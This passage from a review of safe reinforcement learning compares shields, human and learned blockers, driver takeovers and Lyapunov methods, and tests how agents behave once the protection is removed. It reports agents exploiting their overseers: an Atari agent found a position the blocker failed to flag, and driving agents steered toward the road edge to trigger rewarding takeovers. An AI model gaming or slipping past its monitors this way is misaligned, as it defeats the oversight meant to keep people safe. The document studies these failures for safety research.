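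Their shield therefore tracks every state the robot could be in, given its moves and observations so far. It permits an action only if, whatever the robot observes next, a strategy remains that avoids every forbidden state and eventually reaches the goal. To compute the shield, engineers need to know which moves are possible but not how likely they are. The shield also blocks dead ends, which are harmless places from which the robot can no longer reach its goal, so it gives the agent some information about the task as well as about safety.

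The six tasks differ in how much a disaster costs:

| Task | Aim | Reward for success | Reward for disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel | Cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy | 10 | 0 |
| Evade | Reach a door before a faster robot catches the agent | 10 | 0 |
| Rocks | Collect a valuable rock, not a dangerous one, and deliver it | 20 | −10 |
| Avoid | Reach the far corner without being caught by patrolling robots | 1,000 | −1,000 |
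| Intercept | Catch a robot before it leaves the grid | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Obstacle | Find the exit without stepping on a trap | 1,000 | −1,000 |

The main results come from REINFORCE, an algorithm that plays a whole episode and then makes the actions in it more or less likely, depending on the total reward. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and most episodes lasted at most 100 steps. Some agents kept the shield throughout and some never had it. For others, the researchers switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes, either at once or gradually. The table gives the number of violations, averaged over the six tasks:

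| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

Carr and colleagues label these figures as violations per episode, but an episode can contain at most one violation, so the figures must be totals. The unshielded agents broke the safety rule in about 63% of their training episodes. The agents that suddenly lost their shield committed all their violations in the remaining 4,000 episodes, breaking the rule in about 47% of them. The number of episodes covered by the last column is less clear, so its figures are useful mainly for comparing the four conditions.

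The abstract says that agents "remain safe after initial learning in a shielded setting". The table does not support this when the shield is removed suddenly, and supports it only approximately when the shield is removed gradually. Carr and colleagues write that gradual removal cannot prevent all violations. They propose removal mainly for shields that are too conservative, when entering a forbidden state is "unfortunate but not safety-critical".

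### How gradual removal works

Carr and colleagues implemented the shield as a mask, so if it is suddenly removed, the agent can choose actions whose scores were never directly updated during training.

For gradual removal, the researchers apply the shield with probability p and leave the agent free otherwise. They lower p from 1 to 0 as training continues. If q is the probability that the unshielded policy would choose an unsafe action in some state, the probability that it actually executes one there is

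(1 − p) · q

Suppose q is 5% when the shield starts to fade. With p = 0.9, the agent executes an unsafe action on only 0.5% of its visits to that state. Each time, it experiences the real consequences, and learning from them can lower q. If q has fallen to 0.2% by the time p reaches 0.5, the risk per visit is down to 0.1%, although the shield is now off half the time. The method works as long as q falls faster than 1 − p rises. If the shield fades too quickly, the effect is much like removing it all at once.

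How quickly p is lowered therefore matters, but Carr and colleagues say only that it falls from 1 to 0 at a "learning rate α". Without more detail, it is hard to tell how much of the low count of 27 violations was due to good learning and how much to the shield still being on most of the time. The five violations after training are better evidence that the policy itself had improved.

According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, algorithms that are guaranteed to settle on a good policy in an ordinary environment keep that guarantee behind a shield, provided the shield's restrictions stay fixed. A fading shield's restrictions keep changing while p falls, so the guarantee can apply only after p reaches its final value.

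Removing the shield gradually still exposes the agent to real disasters. An average of 27 violations per task is few in a simulator, but 27 crashes of a real vehicle would defeat the shield's purpose.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The results conflict partly because the agents stopped learning at different points. The policy in the Snake study did not change during a test, whereas the agents in the grid tasks kept learning for up to 4,000 episodes after the shield's removal began. The 502 violations after sudden removal therefore come from agents that had already had an average of 1,867 accidents to learn from.

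Carr and colleagues plot the reward at regular intervals after removing the shield, but they give no violation count for the policy at the moment of removal, which would be the closest match to the Snake results. The 47% violation rate over the next 4,000 episodes suggests that the count would have been high. Both studies thus indicate that a policy fresh from shielded training is unsafe on its own. Könighofer and colleagues did not train the shielded Snake agents further, so it is unknown whether they would have caught up.

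The agents that lost their shield ended up safer than those that never had one, probably because unshielded training went very badly in the grid tasks. In Evade, an unshielded agent choosing at random reached the door about 1% of the time, compared with 8% behind a shield. In Obstacle, random unshielded agents crashed after about 12 steps on average, while shielded ones reached the exit after about 47. In Avoid, the unshielded agent learned to hide in a corner, where it scored about −100, although the best policy scores 991. Continued learning does not explain why the formerly shielded agents were safer, since both groups trained for 5,000 episodes and the unshielded agents had more practice without protection.

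An agent that rarely reaches the goal has little success to learn from. A shield helps it reach the goal more often, and the agent keeps some of what it has learned after the shield is switched off. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, shields are also especially likely to reduce the number of trials an agent needs when rewards are sparse. The Snake agents, by contrast, got frequent rewards from apples. The unshielded reckless agent won 870 of 1,000 games, so a shield could do little to help it learn.

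Two experiments by Carr and colleagues show that sparse rewards are only part of this explanation. In one, they rewarded the agents for progress, such as getting closer to the target. The agents learned faster at first, but their final performance could suffer, and those without a shield seemed to take more risks. Shielded agents still did better than unshielded ones. In the other, they let the agents see the full state but kept the rewards sparse. REINFORCE then quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. The main obstacle was therefore the combination of sparse rewards and hidden information. In Snake, the network could see the whole board, so we would expect unshielded training to give good results there too.

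A third possible explanation is how much penalty the agents received, and the evidence for it is mixed. It fits the Snake results fairly well. The ordinary shield gave no penalties for dangerous corridors and produced the weakest policy. The strict informed shield penalised more corridors than the lenient one, and the agent trained with it won 35 more games, although that difference could be chance.

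It fits the grid tasks poorly. Agents that lost the shield gradually had by far the fewest accidents in training, and also the fewest afterwards. The unshielded agents had the most in both periods. In Refuel and Evade, the only penalty for a disaster was that the episode ended and the agent lost the chance of a reward. These results don't show that agents learn nothing from accidents, since a bad policy also causes more of them. But the total number of accidents clearly does not determine how safe the final policy is. An agent may learn more from a few accidents when it already knows how to reach the goal, because it can then compare a failed episode with many successful ones.

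The best support for the penalty explanation comes from a driving experiment. Zoon (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a simulated car to follow traffic on a straight road. The shield went through the car's possible actions in order of preference and executed the first one it predicted to be safe. In one version, the agent received no information about rejected actions. In another, the learning algorithm stored each rejected action as if it had caused a collision. A third version changed the training objective so that the network learned to rank rejected actions below permitted ones.

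Zoon trained five agents with each version and then tested each of them for 100 episodes with the shield off:

| Training | Collisions per km without shield | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Never shielded | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 5.5 ± 0.5 |
| Shield, no information about rejected actions | 1.1 ± 1.8 | 5.2 ± 3.6 |
| Shield, rejected actions stored as collisions | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 6.0 ± 0.4 |
| Shield, changed training objective | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 7.0 ± 0.2 |

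Without information about rejected actions, the agents kept relying on the shield, which still overruled about a third of their actions at the end of training. Some of these agents were much worse than others, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Agents trained with either learning signal had no collisions after the shield was removed, and so did better than the never-shielded cars. The changed objective was less reliable in training. One run failed because of a numerical error, and Zoon replaced that run.

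Zoon suggests that the shield helped by giving the agent more warnings. It rejected actions more often than an unshielded car crashed, and some of those actions would not have led directly to a crash, so the agent learned to keep a wider margin. The same idea worked less well in Snake, probably because the danger there is harder to learn. On a straight road, the risk depends mainly on speed and the distance to the car in front, and braking is nearly always the right response. In Snake, the safety of a corridor depends on the position of two long bodies and the opponent's next move.

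The tests on the road were also short. An episode lasted at most 30 seconds, so at 6 metres per second each policy drove no more than about 18 kilometres in total. Zero collisions over that distance is encouraging but cannot rule out rare failures.

### Few switch-off tests since

In a larger study, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) examined run time assurance, the control engineers' name for a monitor that corrects unsafe commands. They trained 880 agents using two learning algorithms, four types of monitor and several ways of telling the agent about corrections, with ten random seeds for each combination. They then tested the agents with and without the monitor. They conclude that training with such a monitor "always runs the risk of forming dependence".

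Hamilton and colleagues also found that, in some of the earlier studies they tried to replicate, the shielded agents had an easier problem because they started from a narrower range of situations than the unshielded ones. When the team corrected this and other inconsistencies, almost all of the reported advantages disappeared. A test with the shield switched off can mislead in a similar way if every run starts well away from danger, since the policy may then never reach the states it hasn't been trained on.

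Switch-off tests of formal shields from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. In their lava experiments, Pranger and Könighofer compared training with a shield to training without one. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training, which shows that unshielded training does not guarantee a safe policy either. The comparison does not show how the shielded agents would have behaved without the shield.

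*Learning When to Act* (2026) describes a related experiment with controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Policies without a shield moved through a much wider range of states and earned much less reward per step. The paper attributes the shield's benefit both to its influence on training and to its protection in deployment. The comparison does not separate these effects, so it cannot show how a policy trained with the shield would perform without it.

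One likely reason for the shortage of tests is that the mathematical guarantees apply to the policy and the shield together. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, deals with environments whose probabilities are unknown by estimating a range for each probability from data and computing a shield that works for every value in those ranges. With high confidence, the agent then meets the required level of safety during both learning and execution. Researchers who intend to keep the shield on have little reason to test the policy without it, even though that would show what happens if the shield fails.

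## Human overseers who block dangerous actions

For many tasks, nobody can supply the safety rule or environment model that a formal shield needs, but a person watching the agent can recognise an action about to cause harm. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had people veto such actions in three Atari video games, then trained a classifier to take over. They also recorded how often a trained agent still attempted something catastrophic, which is a good indication of how it would have behaved without protection.

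### Four and a half hours of blocking

Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn a task without a single catastrophe. An action counted as catastrophic if the overseer found it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A learner car may drive too slowly, for example, but it may not hit a pedestrian. Training had three stages:

1. A new agent played a slowed-down version of the game for about four and a half hours while a person watched every frame. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person sent a safe action to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty.
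2. The researchers paused the game and trained a blocker, an image-recognition network that imitates the person's decisions.
3. The blocker replaced the person, the game returned to normal speed, and the agent trained for another 12 to 24 hours.

The researchers tuned the blocker to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if it sometimes blocked a harmless action. In their scheme, the blocker stays in place permanently.

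Two of the researchers acted as overseers. In Pong, a table-tennis game, they blocked the agent from moving its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders they stopped it from shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, a chase game, they stopped it from losing a life on the first level. An agent can avoid each of these by changing its action at the last moment, so the overseers needed no skill at the games. Losing a point in Pong would have been harder to prevent, because the agent may make the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier. Blocking actions at the last moment also lets the agent come close to danger, as the minimal shield does in the five-cell example.

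Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the blocker oversaw them, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with. One of them had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and the blocker still stopped every attempt.

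### What the Pong agent still attempted

Saunders and colleagues counted the actions that the blocker stopped after the Pong agent had mastered the game, and found that the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes. This count is a reasonable substitute for testing the agent with the blocker switched off. Until the blocker first stops an action, an episode runs as it would without a blocker, so an unprotected copy of the agent would have entered the forbidden zone in roughly one episode in 100. The count is less informative about what would have happened next, because the blocker always moved the paddle back up.

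The agent had received a penalty for every blocked attempt since the start of training, so why did it keep trying? One possible reason was randomness, since the policy drew each action from a set of probabilities. Another was that continued training kept changing the policy. The researchers separated the two by freezing the policy in some tests and by making the agent always take its most probable action in others:

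| Training | Choice of action | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | Random | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Continues | Most probable | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Frozen | Random | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Frozen | Most probable | 0 (0) |

Freezing the policy cut the random agent's attempts at the fatal action by three quarters and those of the agent without randomness to zero. When training continued, removing the randomness made attempts more frequent, at about one every 13 episodes. This may be because an agent that always takes its most probable action will take the fatal one whenever it ranks first, while a random agent will sometimes choose another.

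Saunders and colleagues conclude that the cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that trains on something new thoroughly forgets something it learned earlier. Once the agent stays out of the forbidden zone, it receives no more penalties there, but training on the rest of the game keeps changing the parameters that all states share. Eventually the fatal action becomes likely again, the agent attempts it, and a new penalty makes it unlikely again. In the trained agent, the probability of a catastrophic action varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3.

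An operator who wants to remove the blocker could therefore freeze the policy first, but the result would depend on when training stopped. The frozen policy would be practically safe in that state if the probability was 10⁻⁹ at that point, but not if it was 0.3.

For a second group of agents, the overseer blocked catastrophes at first, then stopped partway through training but kept the penalties. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any total reward the agent could collect in an episode, so a catastrophe could never benefit the agent. The agents learned to avoid most catastrophes, but the catastrophe rate did not appear to approach zero in any of the three games. The penalty may have been too small in Space Invaders, because the learning algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, but forgetting is a better explanation in Pong.

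### The blocker's own gaps

A blocker learns from examples, so it can have a coverage gap just as the agent can. In Space Invaders, the overseer's first vetoes helped create one. The agent starts on the left of the screen, and after the overseer blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. For many episodes it never moved under the middle or right barrier, so the overseer had nothing to veto there and the blocker would have had no examples of those cases.

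Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for the agent to reach the other barriers would take 70 hours of labelling, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right instead. This worked because they knew which states were missing and could place the agent there, which is easy in a video game.

In Road Runner, the agent found a dangerous situation that the blocker missed. Dying at the right moment makes the player repeat part of the first level, where an agent that has not mastered the second level can score more points. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and for a long time deaths were rare. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for its pursuer, the Coyote. The blocker did not classify that unusual position as dangerous, and the death rate rose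 almost to that of an agent without oversight.

The agent's search for reward had led it to the blocker's mistakes. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. This reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. At the lower rate, an agent would still die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

More labels might close such gaps, but they become expensive just as the agent gets safer. Saunders and colleagues express the overseer's working time C as

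C = t · ρ · N

where t is the time a person needs to judge one frame, N is the number of catastrophe examples the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of frames the person has to watch for each example. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per frame, the blocker needed 120 examples, and one frame in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe:

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The ratio was this low because a new agent blunders into the forbidden zone all the time. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid it, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the overseer had started with such an agent, the same 120 examples would have required

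0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds, or about 110 days

of watching around the clock. In eight-hour shifts, that is about 333 working days to teach a blocker one very simple rule.

Dangerous states can also be rare because they are hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many connected rooms, the agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to visit every room with a ledge to fall from. At 0.8 seconds per frame, one person would have to watch for about two and a half years without a break. An algorithm that learns faster doesn't necessarily help, because it may also learn sooner to avoid the catastrophes that the blocker needs to learn from.

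Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early in training, or letting the overseer rest while the agent is in familiar states. Recent work has pursued the second idea. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a robot to predict when a person would step in, so that it can ask for help and nobody has to watch constantly. *UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further by training a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control, with a human only as a backstop. Such systems save labour, but if the learned component fails to recognise a danger, it does not ask for help. Saunders and colleagues had warned that such an algorithm must not miss a single new catastrophe.

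### Overseers who take the wheel

In most later studies, the overseer takes control for a while instead of vetoing single actions. The training data then include how the agent got into dangerous situations and how a competent driver gets out of them. Several research teams tested the resulting policies without an overseer in scenes the agents had not trained on, mostly using MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic and obstacles.

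*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a trained driving policy as the overseer. In its method, EGPO, this guardian takes over when the agent proposes an action that the guardian would be very unlikely to choose. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduces HACO, which replaces the guardian policy with a person at a steering wheel. Training with HACO took about 50 minutes in total.

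Two other methods rely on a person. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes PVP, which assigns a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action the person overruled. The learning algorithm then spreads these values to other states. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes PPL, in which the person sees a forecast of the car's path over the next second and takes over if that path leads to an accident.

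The table compares each agent, driving alone, with its overseer. A violation is a collision, except that the EGPO figures can also include leaving the road:

| Method | Training steps driven by the overseer | Violations per episode, agent | Violations per episode, overseer | Success, agent | Success, overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | share fell during training | 0.56 | 1.26 | 85% | 86% |
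| HACO | 8,316 of 30,000 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 83% | 98% |
| PVP | 14,600 of 40,000 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 86% | 97% |
| PPL | 2,900 of 10,000 | no figure | no figure | 76% | 95% |

Success means reaching the destination, and a car can get there after hitting something on the way. The rows also come from different experiments with different amounts of training. When Cai and colleagues limited every method to 10,000 steps, PVP reached 46% and HACO 11%.

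The EGPO agent had fewer violations than its guardian, but the agents that learned from people had more than twice as many violations as the people did. Violations were close to zero while the EGPO guardian was active during training, compared with 0.56 per episode when the agent drove alone. Part of that difference may come from the unfamiliar test scenes.

Human overseers greatly reduced the number of accidents during training. HACO had about 30 violations, while an ordinary learning algorithm with a penalty for crashes had 2,760 over a million steps. The two performed about equally well in tests. HACO had 0.79 violations per episode and a success rate of 83%, compared with 0.73 and 82% for the ordinary algorithm.

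The results for PVP are less favourable. It crashed 77 times in training, while the TD3 algorithm, trained without an overseer, crashed 1,740 times. But in tests TD3 crashed 0.47 times per episode, about half as often as PVP, although TD3 reached its destination in only 70% of episodes. TD3 may have benefited from experiencing so many crashes, but it also had 25 times as many training steps, and the two effects cannot be separated in this comparison.

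Newer studies have applied takeovers to real machines. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) reports that two robots learned from scratch in 15 minutes to navigate safely and to follow a person. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a driverless ground vehicle in a similar way. Newer methods do not always test the policy alone. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds automatic shields to human takeovers and reports 0.75 violations per test episode. The shields appear to have stayed on, since the paper credits them with containing simulated attacks on the car during testing.

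### Agents that provoke a takeover

An overseer who drives well can teach the agent to depend on being rescued. In the EGPO study, Peng and colleagues removed the part of the method that discourages takeovers. The agent learned to steer straight for the edge of the road, because the overseer then took over and earned a high reward. Tested alone, the agent left the road in every episode and never reached its destination. In the HACO study, Li and colleagues used a human overseer, and the agent's success rate was also zero without a penalty for causing takeovers.

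The agent learns to associate its bad proposal with the safe outcome of the overseer's intervention, as it does when the designer stores a blocked action without a penalty. The learned value reflects how the agent and overseer perform together, so it is a poor measure of how the agent would perform alone.

A penalty corrects this only if it falls on the right action. People take a moment to react, so by the time they intervene, the agent may already be doing the right thing. When Li and colleagues charged a fixed penalty for each takeover, the car learned to stay at its starting point and not move at all. HACO instead uses a penalty that depends on how far the agent's action a differs from the person's action h:

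penalty = 1 − (a · h) / (|a| |h|)

Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two pairs, so the penalty is 0 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The agent receives the penalty only at the first step of a takeover. If it was already braking when the person stepped in to brake, the penalty is almost 0.

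### How close the agent should get before a takeover

A takeover can supply much of the experience that a cautious shield keeps out of training. The agent approaches the danger by its own choices, and the overseer then demonstrates a rescue from that state. In the five-cell example, the robot would enter cell 1 and the person would demonstrate the action "right". The data would show what happens when a rescue comes too late only in the few accidents that the person fails to prevent.

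HACO agents also reflect the way people rescue a car, which is usually to slow down. Li and colleagues found that the agents drove slowly and often gave way at junctions. When the person took over less often but drove for longer each time, the success rate fell from 83% to 40%, though only one training run used these longer takeovers.

As the agent improves, takeovers become rare, and the agent can forget what it learned from them, much as in Pong. Peng and colleagues noticed this in the PVP study when agents had to pull away at the start of a drive. Pulling away takes only a moment, so few recorded steps show it, and agents sometimes failed to learn it even after several demonstrations. PVP therefore draws half of every training batch from the person's driving, however small its share of the data. In a second simulator, CARLA, success fell from 73% to 33% without this rule.

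A harder problem is that a careful overseer takes over early, while the car is still safe, much as the cautious shield does. Cai and colleagues point out that the demonstrations then come from safe states, while the agent will continue into risky ones when it drives alone. PPL tries to fill this gap. When the person overrules an action, the method predicts the next few states the car would have reached and assumes the person would have preferred the same correction in each. The agent learns from these predicted states without having to enter them.

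Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent's expected reward falls short of the person's by an amount of order

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

The term ε measures the agent's error in fitting its training data. δ_dist measures how much the states in those data differ from the states the agent visits when it drives alone, so it plays a role similar to the coverage coefficient. δ_pref measures how often the assumed correction is wrong. Forecasting further ahead adds more of the risky states to the data and reduces δ_dist, but it increases δ_pref, because a swerve that is correct now may be wrong half a second later. Forecasting four steps (0.4 seconds) ahead worked best in the driving tests.

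In a version of the experiment that used a trained policy as overseer, agents that learned from both the demonstrations and the imagined states succeeded in 81% of episodes, compared with 42% for agents that learned from the demonstrations alone. Some of the gain may come from learning which actions to avoid, which plain demonstrations do not show.

Late takeovers, by contrast, leave plenty of near-catastrophe states in the data, but the recordings show a car that reacts only when danger is already close. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used 11,162 takeovers on roads in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai to improve a driving model that had learned by imitating experts. They then tested the model in 587 difficult scenarios that they had reconstructed in a simulator from other takeovers.

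The original model handled 70.9% of the scenarios without a collision or other failure. Direct imitation of the recorded drives raised this to 75.3%, but performance got slightly worse when another car cut in or when the model had to pass an obstacle despite oncoming traffic. Ren and colleagues then shifted the drivers' corrections 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier and added variations of the model's own plans. A second network chose the most suitable of these paths for the seconds before each takeover. The model trained on the chosen paths succeeded in 81.6% of scenarios. In one scenario, a pedestrian stepped into the road. The original model braked too gently and hit the person, while the new one braked earlier and harder and nearly stopped.

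*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) similarly argues that driving models end up with small safety margins if they learn only from what happens after a takeover. Its method therefore also trains them on the period before the takeover.

Moving a correction forward does not add a real experience of danger, and the shifted path can be wrong. Some of the shifted paths in the study by Ren and colleagues ran off the road, so the method needed a network to choose among them. Replacing a recorded path whenever an alternative scored higher worked slightly less well than replacing only about a third of the paths before takeovers. The best model still failed in 18% of the simulated scenarios, in which the other vehicles followed their recorded routes and did not react to it.

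## Lyapunov methods that explore only inside a region known to be safe

Control engineers can often calculate how close to danger the agent may go, instead of relying on a human overseer's judgment. They use a Lyapunov function to find a region from which a given policy always brings the system back to rest, and they let the agent explore only there. The region can grow as the agent learns, so the coverage gap can shrink during training, which does not happen with a shield whose margins are fixed.

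### A quantity that falls at every step

An example is a pendulum standing upright on a motorised hinge. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore its speed and describe it only by its lean x, in degrees. In each time step, gravity increases the lean by 20% and the motor can reduce it by up to 3 degrees. The policy pushes back as hard as necessary, up to that maximum.

Let v(x) = x² measure how far the pendulum is from rest, where x is its lean in degrees. At 10 degrees, gravity increases the lean to 12 and the motor reduces it to 9, so v falls from 100 to 81. At 20 degrees, gravity increases the lean to 24 and the motor reduces it only to 21, so v rises from 400 to 441 and the pendulum is falling. At 15 degrees, gravity adds the same 3 degrees that the motor removes, so v stays at 225.

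Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use the general version of this test. A Lyapunov function v is smooth, equals zero at rest and is positive everywhere else. The test asks whether v falls in the next step:

v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

Here π(x) is the action the policy picks in state x, and f(x, π(x)) is the state that follows. A level set contains all states with v(x) ≤ c. If the inequality holds everywhere in a level set except at the rest state, the set is a region of attraction, which means a system that starts there never leaves and eventually comes to rest. For the pendulum, any c below 225 meets this condition, so the region covers all leans of less than 15 degrees. The engineer only has to check single steps, not simulate a whole recovery.

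The safe region depends on the policy as well as the machine. A policy that never pushes back by more than 1 degree per step has a region of only 5 degrees on the same pendulum.

Finding a suitable v can be hard. For mechanical systems, energy is often a good candidate. In reinforcement learning, another candidate is the total cost the agent will accumulate before it comes to rest. If every state except rest has a positive cost, this total falls at each step by the cost of that step. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a function of this type in their experiment.

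### Enlarging the region from inside

Berkenkamp and colleagues' method must start with a rough model of the system and a policy that works close to rest. They describe this starting policy as "explicitly not safe" anywhere else.

A Gaussian process then learns how the real system differs from the rough model. This is a statistical model that gives a prediction together with a margin of error, and the margin shrinks near recorded data. Learning proceeds in a loop:

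1. Train the policy on the current model.
2. Find the largest level set in which v falls at every step, even if the model is as wrong as its margin allows.
3. List the state-action pairs in this region whose next state is certain, within the margin, to stay in the region. Try the pair about which the model is least certain.
4. Update the model with the result and start again.

Suppose the engineers know only that gravity adds between 15% and 25% to the lean. They have to assume 25%, so they can certify the timid policy only up to 4 degrees. They can certify a policy that uses the motor's full power up to 12 degrees. If further measurements narrow the range to between 18% and 21%, the certified region grows to about 14.3 degrees, close to the true limit of 15.

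The third step also determines which actions appear in the data. With a certified region of 12 degrees, the agent may try doing nothing at a lean of 9 degrees, because the lean can reach 11.25 at worst. At 11 degrees, doing nothing could lead to 13.75, so the agent has to push. The data near the border therefore contain successful corrections but no mistakes, much like those from the minimal shield in the five-cell example. When exploration reaches the border, the current policy takes over as a backup.

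Berkenkamp and colleagues prove three results for an idealised version of the algorithm, all of which hold at once with high probability. The certified region always lies inside the true one, and no experiment takes the system out of the true region. After a finite number of measurements, the agent has also explored at least as much as an ideal learner that knows the effect of every safe action almost exactly. The practical version keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee.

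These proofs assume that the system responds smoothly to small changes and that the model's margins of error are correct. Those margins can be badly wrong when the model has narrow data, as they were in Kushwaha and Biron's drone experiments.

The method is also hard to scale. It checks the inequality on a grid of states and adds a safety margin for the states between grid points. With 100 points for each variable, a pendulum, which has two variables (angle and speed), needs 10,000 checks, while a drone with 12 variables would need 10²⁴. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a finer grid only where it is needed.

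### The pendulum experiment and the states outside

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum, whose motor was too weak to stop it from falling once it tilted past a certain angle. Their rough model had too low a mass and no friction, so the starting policy applied too little torque and kept the pendulum up only within a small region. The new policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each.

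After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and the network controlled the pendulum far better than the starting policy did. The pendulum never fell during learning. The researchers plot the regions but don't give their sizes. They also used simpler error margins than the theory requires, and these hold with high probability for each state separately but not for all states at once.

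The method gives no guarantee outside the certified region, though the policy may still recover there. Berkenkamp and colleagues compared the certified region with the trained network's true region of attraction and found that the true region was larger. This required determining where the network recovers and where it doesn't, including in states without a certificate. Of the Lyapunov studies in this section, this one comes closest to a switch-off test, and its result is mildly encouraging. The comparison doesn't show how many of the remaining failures a better policy could have prevented, since beyond some angle the motor cannot stop the pendulum from falling.

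The network may succeed outside the region partly because its training objective covers the whole grid of states, with the model predicting what would happen in each. The network was therefore trained to recover the pendulum from states that the real one never entered. But the model had no measurements from those states, and Berkenkamp and colleagues note that most rough models get worse further from rest. Such predictions may be good enough for a pendulum, whose physics changes smoothly with the angle, but they would be less reliable for a walking robot whose foot starts to slip.

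### A budget for danger

Many tasks have no resting state to return to. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses Lyapunov functions to limit the danger an agent meets on average. The designer gives each state x a danger score d(x), such as 1 for each step on an obstacle and 0 elsewhere, and sets a limit d₀ on the expected total per episode. A Markov decision process with such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process.

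A limit on a total is awkward for an agent that decides one step at a time, because whether it can afford to cross an obstacle now depends on what it will do later. The Lyapunov function L solves this by giving every state its own budget. The budget of the starting state may not exceed d₀, and in every state the policy has to satisfy

d(x) + Σₐ π(a | x) · Σ P(x′ | x, a) · L(x′) ≤ L(x)

The second sum runs over the possible next states x′. The inequality means that the current danger cost plus the expected budget of the next state may not exceed the current budget. If the agent is on an obstacle with a budget of 5, the budgets of the next states may average at most 4. Applying the inequality at every step shows that the expected total danger cost from the start is at most d₀.

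To build L, the method starts from a baseline policy that already meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 5 obstacle crossings, and the baseline averages 2 crossings and 30 steps per episode. Dividing the 3 unused crossings by 30 steps gives an allowance of 0.1 per step. The budget of a state is the expected number of crossings from there under the baseline, plus 0.1 for each expected remaining step. In every state, a new policy may choose actions that make the expected next budget up to 0.1 higher than the baseline's. The new policy then becomes the baseline, and the algorithm calculates a new budget.

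If the calculations are exact, every policy in this sequence meets the limit. The older Lagrangian method adds a weighted danger cost to the ordinary cost and adjusts the weight until the agent meets the limit, so policies along the way can be unsafe.

Chow and colleagues tested the approach on a 25-by-25 grid. An agent received a reward of 1,000 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for each move, and 5% of its moves went in a random direction. It could pass through obstacles, but each step on one counted towards the limit. When the algorithms were given the map and the probabilities, the Lyapunov method called safe policy iteration met the limit and performed well at every obstacle density from 0 to 50%. More conservative methods, such as giving each step an equal share of the limit, also met it but hardly improved on their cautious starting policy. The Lagrangian method began to exceed the limit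 as obstacles became denser.

In a second set of tests, the agents learned from experience under limits of 1 and 5 crossings. They started with a randomised policy, so the early episodes were not necessarily safe. Once a Lyapunov agent had found a policy within the limit, all its later policies stayed within it. The Lagrangian agents were more likely to exceed the limit and often earned less reward.

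The guarantee limits only the average number of crossings from the usual starting state. A limit of 1 crossing per episode therefore permits a policy that has none in 999 episodes and 1,000 in the next. If something moves the agent into the middle of a field of obstacles, where the baseline would average 12 more crossings, the budget there is at least 12, so the inequality still holds but gives the agent little protection.

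### Correcting the network or correcting its actions

A robot with continuous states and actions has infinitely many states in which to check the budget. A follow-up paper, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019), proposes two ways to enforce the budget, and the choice between them matters for anyone who wants to remove the protection later.

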